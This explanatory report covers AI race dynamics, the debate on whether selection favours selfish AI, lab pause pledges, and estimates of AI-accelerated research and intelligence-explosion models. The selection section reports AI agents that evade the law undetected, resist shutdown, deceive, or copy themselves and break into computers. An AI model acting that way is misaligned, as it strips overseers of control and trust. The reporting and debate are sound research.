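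Information can also increase the risk. If the two developers in the first example know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a stronger reason to cut safety precautions. However, Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to build.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't predictions about real companies. The model has one race and one prize, whereas AI companies release new products every few months and may lose customers after an accident. It also assumes that everyone knows how much risk a shortcut adds. Real developers disagree about this, and a company that thinks its system is harmless will see no reason to slow down. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several independent actors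 decides the outcome for everyone. A disaster could then happen without any enmity between developers, because one of them was too optimistic.

### The United States and China

Much of the talk about an AI race is about countries. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the American government fund an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that authoritarian governments might build models "more powerful than those built by the US" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

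Leopold Aschenbrenner made a well-known case for racing in June 2024. He argued that if the United States were well ahead, it could use part of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He also feared that superintelligence in the wrong hands could make a totalitarian government permanent.

Rendall and colleagues think that fear is reasonable, but they doubt the plan. It requires China to accept an American lead without attacking first, and then either to accept American terms or to lose its government without causing more harm than the United States could bear. It also requires the American government to care about alignment once it is ahead, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

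They also argue that a race could cause a war. Faster weapons leave less time for human decisions, which might tempt a government to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear missiles. AI capability is much harder to measure than a missile stockpile, so both sides might expect to win a conflict. A government might also attack if it saw its rival's AI improving so fast that it would soon be unable to defend itself. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless, but they consider the risk greater if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan adds to the danger, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

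It is unclear whether the United States and China are really racing. Rendall and colleagues (2026) conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behaviour don't clearly show that it is trying to be first. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" are almost entirely responsible for constructing and promoting the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from light regulation.

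This evidence is limited because a government racing in secret would also say little in public. Chinese companies do compete hard, and Axios reports that their open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closing the gap with American ones. But wanting a strong AI industry is different from staking national security on reaching superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues worry mainly that American talk of a race could cause one, because China may feel compelled to join if it believes the United States is already racing.

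A different reply is that the comparison with an arms race is wrong. A country that wins an ordinary arms race is usually safer than the one that loses. If nobody can control superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and the AI itself may be the winner. Rendall and colleagues support this point by citing the researcher Katja Grace, who wrote the 2023 *Time* essay *AI is not an arms race*.

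In the race model, suppose a country is sure to win if it rushes, but rushing carries a 50 percent chance of disaster. If a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, rushing is worth 0.5. If the country's enmity is 0.4, a careful rival's success is worth 0.6, so the country does better to let the rival win. If the rival would be equally careless, its victory is worth only half of 0.6, or 0.3, and rushing is better. The case for racing therefore depends on believing that the other side would take at least comparable risks, or that life under its victory would be almost as bad as a catastrophe. It also depends on the size of the risk, which a government that doubts the whole argument about control will put close to zero.

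### Does natural selection favour selfish AI?

The race model concerns decisions by people. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a stronger claim, that competition will act on AI systems themselves in the way that evolution acts on living things. Natural selection doesn't require genes. It requires only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

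- Variation: individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users already adapt AI systems to different purposes.
- Retention: each generation resembles the one before. Developers build new models with the designs, data and training methods of earlier ones, and they can copy software exactly.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others. People copy and imitate the AI systems that sell.

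Hendrycks argues that selection usually produces selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a thing's own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Male lions kill cubs that other males have fathered, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon die out. For AI, he imagines one company that tells its agents not to break the law and another that tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they earn more, and other companies copy them. Agents that resist being switched off, or that make themselves indispensable to a power grid or a bank, would also last longer. Such behaviour could spread fast because software can go through many generations in a short time. Even if some developers built well-behaved systems, worse-behaved ones would outcompete them.

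Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but point out that dogs do too. People have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, and have killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Selection is blind in the wild, where nobody controls it, but in domestication people decide which animals breed, and the result depends on what those people want. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection that covers both cases, then draws conclusions that hold only for the blind kind.

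So far, AI systems are domesticated in this sense, because people decide which models to train, change and release. Models such as GPT-4 do not produce their successors through natural selection. AI development also differs from biological evolution in that companies borrow freely from one another and engineers make large, deliberate changes.

Market competition doesn't have to reward dangerous products. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines, regulators set standards and accidents are expensive. Nuclear power has also become safer. Boudry and Friederich admit that these comparisons are imperfect, because engineers understand reactors and aircraft far better than they understand neural networks, and AI can go wrong in many more ways. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI for killing,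 as people have bred dogs for fighting.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what survives, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. But they find the comparison with farm animals too reassuring. Farmers select for milk or fur colour, which has little effect on their ability to control a cow, whereas developers select for intelligence, and human control depends on the gap in intelligence between people and what they breed. In their later *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they add that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures even when people are fully in charge of the breeding.

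In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that chess programs have grown far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability alone doesn't create a wish to dominate. But it is weaker evidence about agents that work on open-ended tasks because, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, a chess program has no idea of its own situation. Boudry's stronger argument is that a company retrains a model when it finds deceptive behaviour, so deception makes a system less likely to survive. This works as long as the company can recognise the deception.

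Two kinds of evidence would help settle the dispute. The first is whether AI systems begin to copy and alter themselves for many generations without human approval. There are early signs of copying in experiments that Müller and colleagues cite. In some, models copied themselves without an explicit instruction, and in others they broke into computers to do so. The copies would still have to vary, pass on their variations, and go through repeated selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves, comes closer, but Boudry notes that people chose the programming tests that determine which versions survive.

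The second question is whether customers and developers, while still in charge, prefer systems with worse traits. If deceptive agents spread faster than honest ones over many generations and passed on their deceptiveness, Hendrycks would be right even though people were doing the selecting. Nobody has shown that this happens. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators assess how far an AI system and the software around it can evolve, using measurable thresholds to decide when controls should apply.

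For now, the evidence favours Boudry and Friederich. People still control which AI systems reproduce, and they punish the selfish behaviour they detect. But both sides agree that AI reproducing freely in the wild would be dangerous, and Boudry thinks someone will probably release such a system eventually, by accident or on purpose. He expects defenders to contain it, much as they contain computer viruses. Even if AI systems don't evolve by natural selection, people could lose control of them if competition leads people to skip precautions.

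### Attempts to slow down

Anthropic's experience is the clearest test of whether a company will restrain itself while its rivals carry on. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of AI capability and the protections each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment.

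Anthropic's explanation was close to the logic of the race model. It said that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company had also hoped that the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but the industry had not done so. Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred that the company respond flexibly rather than bind itself in advance.

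Critics can fairly answer that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, and that Anthropic dropped its promise as that disadvantage grew. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, announced his resignation. Fortune (2026) reports his complaint that both companies care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company would gladly stop if others did or is using the race as an excuse, because it would give the same explanation in either case.

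Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause, but a few months later, in June, it proposed a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). On 28 July, employees of several competing companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison gives the number of signatories as 1,324. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

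Employees of frontier AI labs warned in an open letter that AI able to automate AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (reproduced by Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing all frontier AI development at once.

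The 2026 statement made a modest request, and its signatories did not promise to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself, with a neutral party to check that everybody complied (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An October 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. More than 50,000 people had signed that letter by the time the Center for AI Safety described it. But the signatories of the 2026 statement included people in the race to build more capable AI, and their description of the problem matches the prisoner's dilemma almost exactly.

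Some American legislators want the companies to act without waiting for such tools. In September 2026, the main sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the leading companies to set a common pace, which they thought was probably the only kind of measure that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). One objection is that letting these companies set the pace would give a few large firms a great deal of power. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, made a similar complaint about safety decisions taken behind closed doors, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

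Governments can interfere with the AI race when they want to. In the summer of 2026, as Nolan describes, the American government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and it forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI also chose to pause some of its own training after a security breach that summer. So the pressures behind AI progress don't make restraint impossible. But these interruptions were brief, and delaying the release of a finished model doesn't stop a company from training the next one.

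A lasting slowdown would require the United States and China to accept inspections to verify each other's compliance. Rendall and colleagues doubt that even a verifiable agreement could hold forever, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. They see more promise in joint research on AI safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so the United States and China each have a reason to share what they learn about preventing that, even while they compete in other areas.

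## How much AI research does AI already do, and has it sped up progress?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. This doesn't prove that AI progress is speeding up, although people often cite it as proof. The share of code that AI writes, the productivity of researchers and the pace of AI progress are three different quantities, and the share of code can change greatly while the pace changes only slightly.

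### From code to progress

Suppose coding makes up 40 percent of a research team's work, and AI makes it ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 64, with 4 for coding and 60 for everything else, so the team works about 1.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 60 days, so the team could work at most about 1.7 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, whose AI model Claude writes code so fast that human review has become the constraint.

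Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor either. They need computing power to test their ideas, and part of progress comes from larger training runs. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by a group that studies AI safety, offers a rough formula in which every quantity is a multiple of its old value:

software progress = (researcher speed)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

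Redwood also assumes that software accounts for two-thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs for the rest. If compute for experiments stays the same, a team that works 1.6 times faster makes software progress about 1.3 times faster and overall AI progress about 1.2 times faster, even though coding became ten times faster. The exponents are guesses. Redwood considers any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for researcher speed, which would put the overall speedup between 10 and 24 percent.

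Because AI makes code easier to write, people also produce code they would otherwise never have written. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to spend four years on them, so Claude did not save four years of labour. For this reason Redwood Research guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code.

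### What the companies count

Anthropic has published the most on this question. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure doesn't measure how hard the code was to write or how much direction people gave.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa, a METR researcher who modelled the figure in a personal capacity, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase the amount of code only so far. In the example above, if every project needed a fixed amount of code, the team could produce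 at most 1.7 times as much code. The eightfold rise suggests that engineers now write far more code for each result.

A newer measure covers all the work of making Anthropic's models. In September 2026 the company divided that work into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did, on a scale from no AI to full automation. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, Claude led 1 percent of the work in March and 26 percent in August. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction and a person then approved the result. Anthropic rated none of the work as fully automated.

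Claude helped produce these ratings, which is a weakness. Anthropic compared them with ratings from its staff, which matched exactly 59 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 percent of the time, so the ratings are at least no noisier than human ones. But the tasks Claude leads may not be the ones that were holding up research.

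OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was running coding agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure counts running time, so eight hours spent on a failed attempt add as much as eight hours spent on a successful one. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though researchers also had much more computing power.

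OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in agent use.

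AI does best when somebody else has set the goal. In one Anthropic test, a model has to make a small training program run faster without changing its results. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Evidence on research judgement is thinner. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour and had models propose the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the proposals with what the researcher did. It rated the best model's proposal above the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the test can show that models are improving, but not that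 they have better judgement than researchers.

### How much faster do researchers work?

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower but found the general claim plausible.

Redwood doubted the fourfold figure in Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview. When the figure appeared, nobody outside Anthropic could tell what it meant, and Redwood lists several possibilities. It could mean AI helps as much as if all employees did everything, including thinking and holding meetings, four times faster. It could mean AI is worth as much as quadrupling the staff, which is a much smaller benefit because a team of four rarely gets four times as much done as one person. Or it could mean last week's work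 would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a smaller benefit still because people would have chosen different work without AI.

If employees did everything four times faster, Redwood's formula implies that AI progress would go 1.75 times faster. At the time, Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that AI made employees about 1.55 times faster. By the same formula, that would speed up progress by only about 18 percent.

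People's estimates of their own speed can be unreliable. In a 2025 trial, described in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), software developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is probably out of date, but people could still misjudge their speed. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

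### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizons are based on measured task performance, not on people's impressions of their own productivity. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people needed. A model's horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success.

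Suppose a model completes 90 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of five-hour tasks and 10 percent of fifty-hour tasks. Its time horizon is five hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long humans take, so the model may need only minutes for a five-hour task. A company that needs 90 percent reliability could trust this model only with tasks of half an hour or less.

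The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and roughly 17 hours by April 2026. But most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore added harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon used to double every seven months, but Anthropic notes that it now doubles roughly every four, which is about eightfold growth a year.

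Most of METR's test tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so the tests probably favour the skills that are improving fastest. The November update included some work that requires judgement, and models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

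Epoch AI found a similar gap. In November it gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its capabilities index. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Office tasks often depend on knowing what colleagues want, which tests with fixed answers don't measure.

Time horizons also can't show why AI is improving. The 2024 speedup probably came from reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and it happened when AI still wrote very little of the companies' code. To show that AI is now accelerating its own development, researchers would have to find a more recent speedup and rule out causes such as these.

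### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR tried to measure this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

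METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. The estimate changes with the choice of models and method.

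| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, with fewer unreleased models | about 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other companies' models added | 1.4 times |
| METR, range across alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

METR has two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025 and has been catching up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or the rivals' older models may have been tuned more closely to the tests, in which case their early scores were inflated and 1.4 is too low.

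The estimated speedup also depends on when the faster trend is assumed to begin. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's own calculations from the spring, in which the pace had risen 1.86-fold if the new trend started with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it started one model later, with Opus 4.6. There were so few models after the start of the new trend that a single very strong one, Mythos Preview, largely determined the estimate.

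METR's access to unreleased models helps with this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out. Writers at the publication Scheme, cited by Globaia, disagree and think a one-off jump still fits the data equally well. If the jump came from one bigger training run, they put the real speedup at 1.2 to 1.5.

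METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. AI contributes mainly by assisting researchers. It can't yet independently make major contributions to the most important parts of training.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR also says that much of this evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. The public is left with a chart that supports a wide range of answers and the judgement of METR, an independent team that saw more of the evidence.

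Anthropic described AI's effect on its research speed differently to the public and to METR. Its August 2026 risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate Anthropic gave METR was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

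### How much acceleration is there?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result and concludes that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence. Because training compute also contributes to progress, AI would have to make software improve two to three times faster. If researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times because the easiest improvements are now running out faster. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

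By Redwood's formula, AI caused a doubling only if it made researchers 5.3 times faster, so anyone who doubts that speedup can also doubt the doubling. Only months earlier, Redwood had guessed that researchers were 1.55 times faster. A large change in researcher speed is possible, since the share of Anthropic's work led by Claude rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August. But the staff estimates are weak support for the high figure, because this kind of evidence has misled people before.

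It is harder to tell whether progress has sped up at other companies. Google, quoted by Chan and colleagues, reports that it uses AI in almost all of its coding, technical design and work on research ideas, though how much varies by task. This describes how widely its staff use AI but doesn't measure how much faster its models are improving.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and many people there have the impression that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. But the figures OpenAI published in September cover agent use, experiments and success on tasks, not the pace of progress. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's progress has sped up either.

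Epoch's public index does not clearly show whether progress has sped up. Up to September 2026, OpenAI's best models had improved at about the pace that had been usual since 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, eight points more than GPT-6 Astra. That higher score could be the start of a steeper trend or the result of a single good model.

Progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks has probably sped up by a factor of between 1.3 and 2, and AI was probably a major cause by the autumn of 2026. Nobody has shown that the pace of progress has doubled across the industry, or that work that depends on judgement has sped up by a comparable amount.

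## Could AI that improves AI set off an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The speedup at Anthropic is far smaller, but it suggests that AI can help build better AI. Such a feedback loop can still slow down, because researchers find the easier ideas first. The outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

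Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy example. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out.

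If the number of papers needed for each doubling instead rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and progress keeps speeding up. Progress speeds up as long as the number of papers needed less than doubles each time, and slows down if it more than doubles.

Most of this research holds the number of chips constant. A company can start using better software almost immediately, whereas new chips and factories take years.

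### The growth model

Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists apply to innovation in general:

increase in A per unit of time = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate unless the workforce grows.

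Suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting this into the formula gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Researchers usually express the relationship between λ and β as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

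The model is less reliable when software becomes more capable instead of cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues must then assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in capability, which they admit is questionable. If many mediocre researchers can't replace one genius, the assumption understates what better AI would contribute.

In their main example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of today's pace. The next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take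 about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is unusually high. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. With a λ of 1 and the same r, progress still accelerates, with each doubling taking about 82 percent as long as the last, but the tenfold speedup arrives after about 23 months instead of 17.

### How strong are diminishing returns?

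Researchers estimate r from historical data by comparing how fast software efficiency and cumulative research effort grew. If software efficiency doubles twice while cumulative research effort doubles once, r is 2. Tadepalli collected several such estimates and added a new one, based on the cost of running AI models instead of training them.

| Field or measure | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
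| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The first two estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose work Chan and colleagues used for their example. Ho and Whitfill's 90 percent credible interval for the third field is wider still, from 0.38 to 2.71. The central estimates mostly favour acceleration, but most of the ranges include values at which progress would fizzle out.

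The historical figures may also be too high, because computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and without that growth the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found would shrink. Forethought guessed that r was between 1 and 4 before adjusting for this, and between about 0.5 and 2 afterwards. However, most estimates leave out the gains from post-training, which may make them too low. The usual measure of research effort, the number of people publishing in a field, could bias the result either way.

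*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how close the loop of AI improving AI already is to sustaining itself. It estimates that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop sustains itself only if those points roughly double research effort, which requires research productivity to rise by about 15 percent per point. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that it has risen by about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, each doubling of effective compute raises research effort by only about half.

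They conclude that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, though the gain per point had been rising. They set the returns to research at 1. If the returns were 1.4, the threshold would fall to about 11 percent, close to the 9 percent they observed. An error of a few points in either figure could therefore reverse the conclusion, and the 9 percent depends partly on engineers' own estimates of their productivity.

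### Millions of researchers sharing the same chips

The 17-month example starts from today's pace, but full automation would also enlarge the workforce at the outset. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this increase using OpenAI, which has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In tests of AI research skills, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day for a person. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while leading AI companies employ thousands today. The true number of tokens per researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

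This estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's models. The first ones might cost far more. In one case Forethought considers, an AI needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The company would also have to stop serving customers to devote all its computing power to research. But these obstacles might not last long, because each efficiency gain makes every copy cheaper to run. Forethought's rough guess is that full automation would cut the time software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two.

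Even 20 million capable researchers would need to run experiments. If they replaced 2,000 people and shared the same chips, each would have one ten-thousandth of the computing power that each person had for experiments. An explosion therefore depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments per researcher.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine whether labour and computing power can replace each other. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, this suggests that one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is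 below 1, the scarce input limits progress.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. The first counted all the computing power used for research and gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion. The second counted how many experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models and gave an elasticity of about zero. In that case, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, so an explosion would be possible only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

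The data cannot show which version is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Whitfill and Wu warn that if the true ratio changed much over the years, their second result could be badly wrong.

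Forethought expects AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of experiments. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and learn more from small tests. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power.

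The first of these replies is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu point out that an efficiency gain reduces the computing power needed for the largest training runs and for experiments by the same proportion. A company that uses the gain to train a more capable model can't run any more experiments at the new model's scale than it could at the old one's. The reply works only if small experiments remain informative, and nobody knows how far they do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing the results, which would be expensive but would provide much better evidence than old payroll data.

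### Data and tasks that resist automation

A shortage of human-written text matters less for AI research than for many other subjects, because an AI agent can change a training method, run it and measure whether it worked. These experiments produce new data about the skill AI needs to improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI could accelerate narrowly, with rapid gains in algorithms, mathematics and programming but slower gains in the skills that most of the economy uses.

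A simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* shows why intelligence helps less when tests are slow. A more intelligent agent is better at choosing which hypothesis to test, but every agent takes equally long to test it. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is useful, and an agent guesses at random whenever it can't identify a useful one. An agent that identifies one 90 percent of the time will succeed in 91 percent of its tests, while an agent that identifies one 10 percent of the time will succeed in 19 percent. The first agent is nine times better at choosing but progresses only about five times faster.

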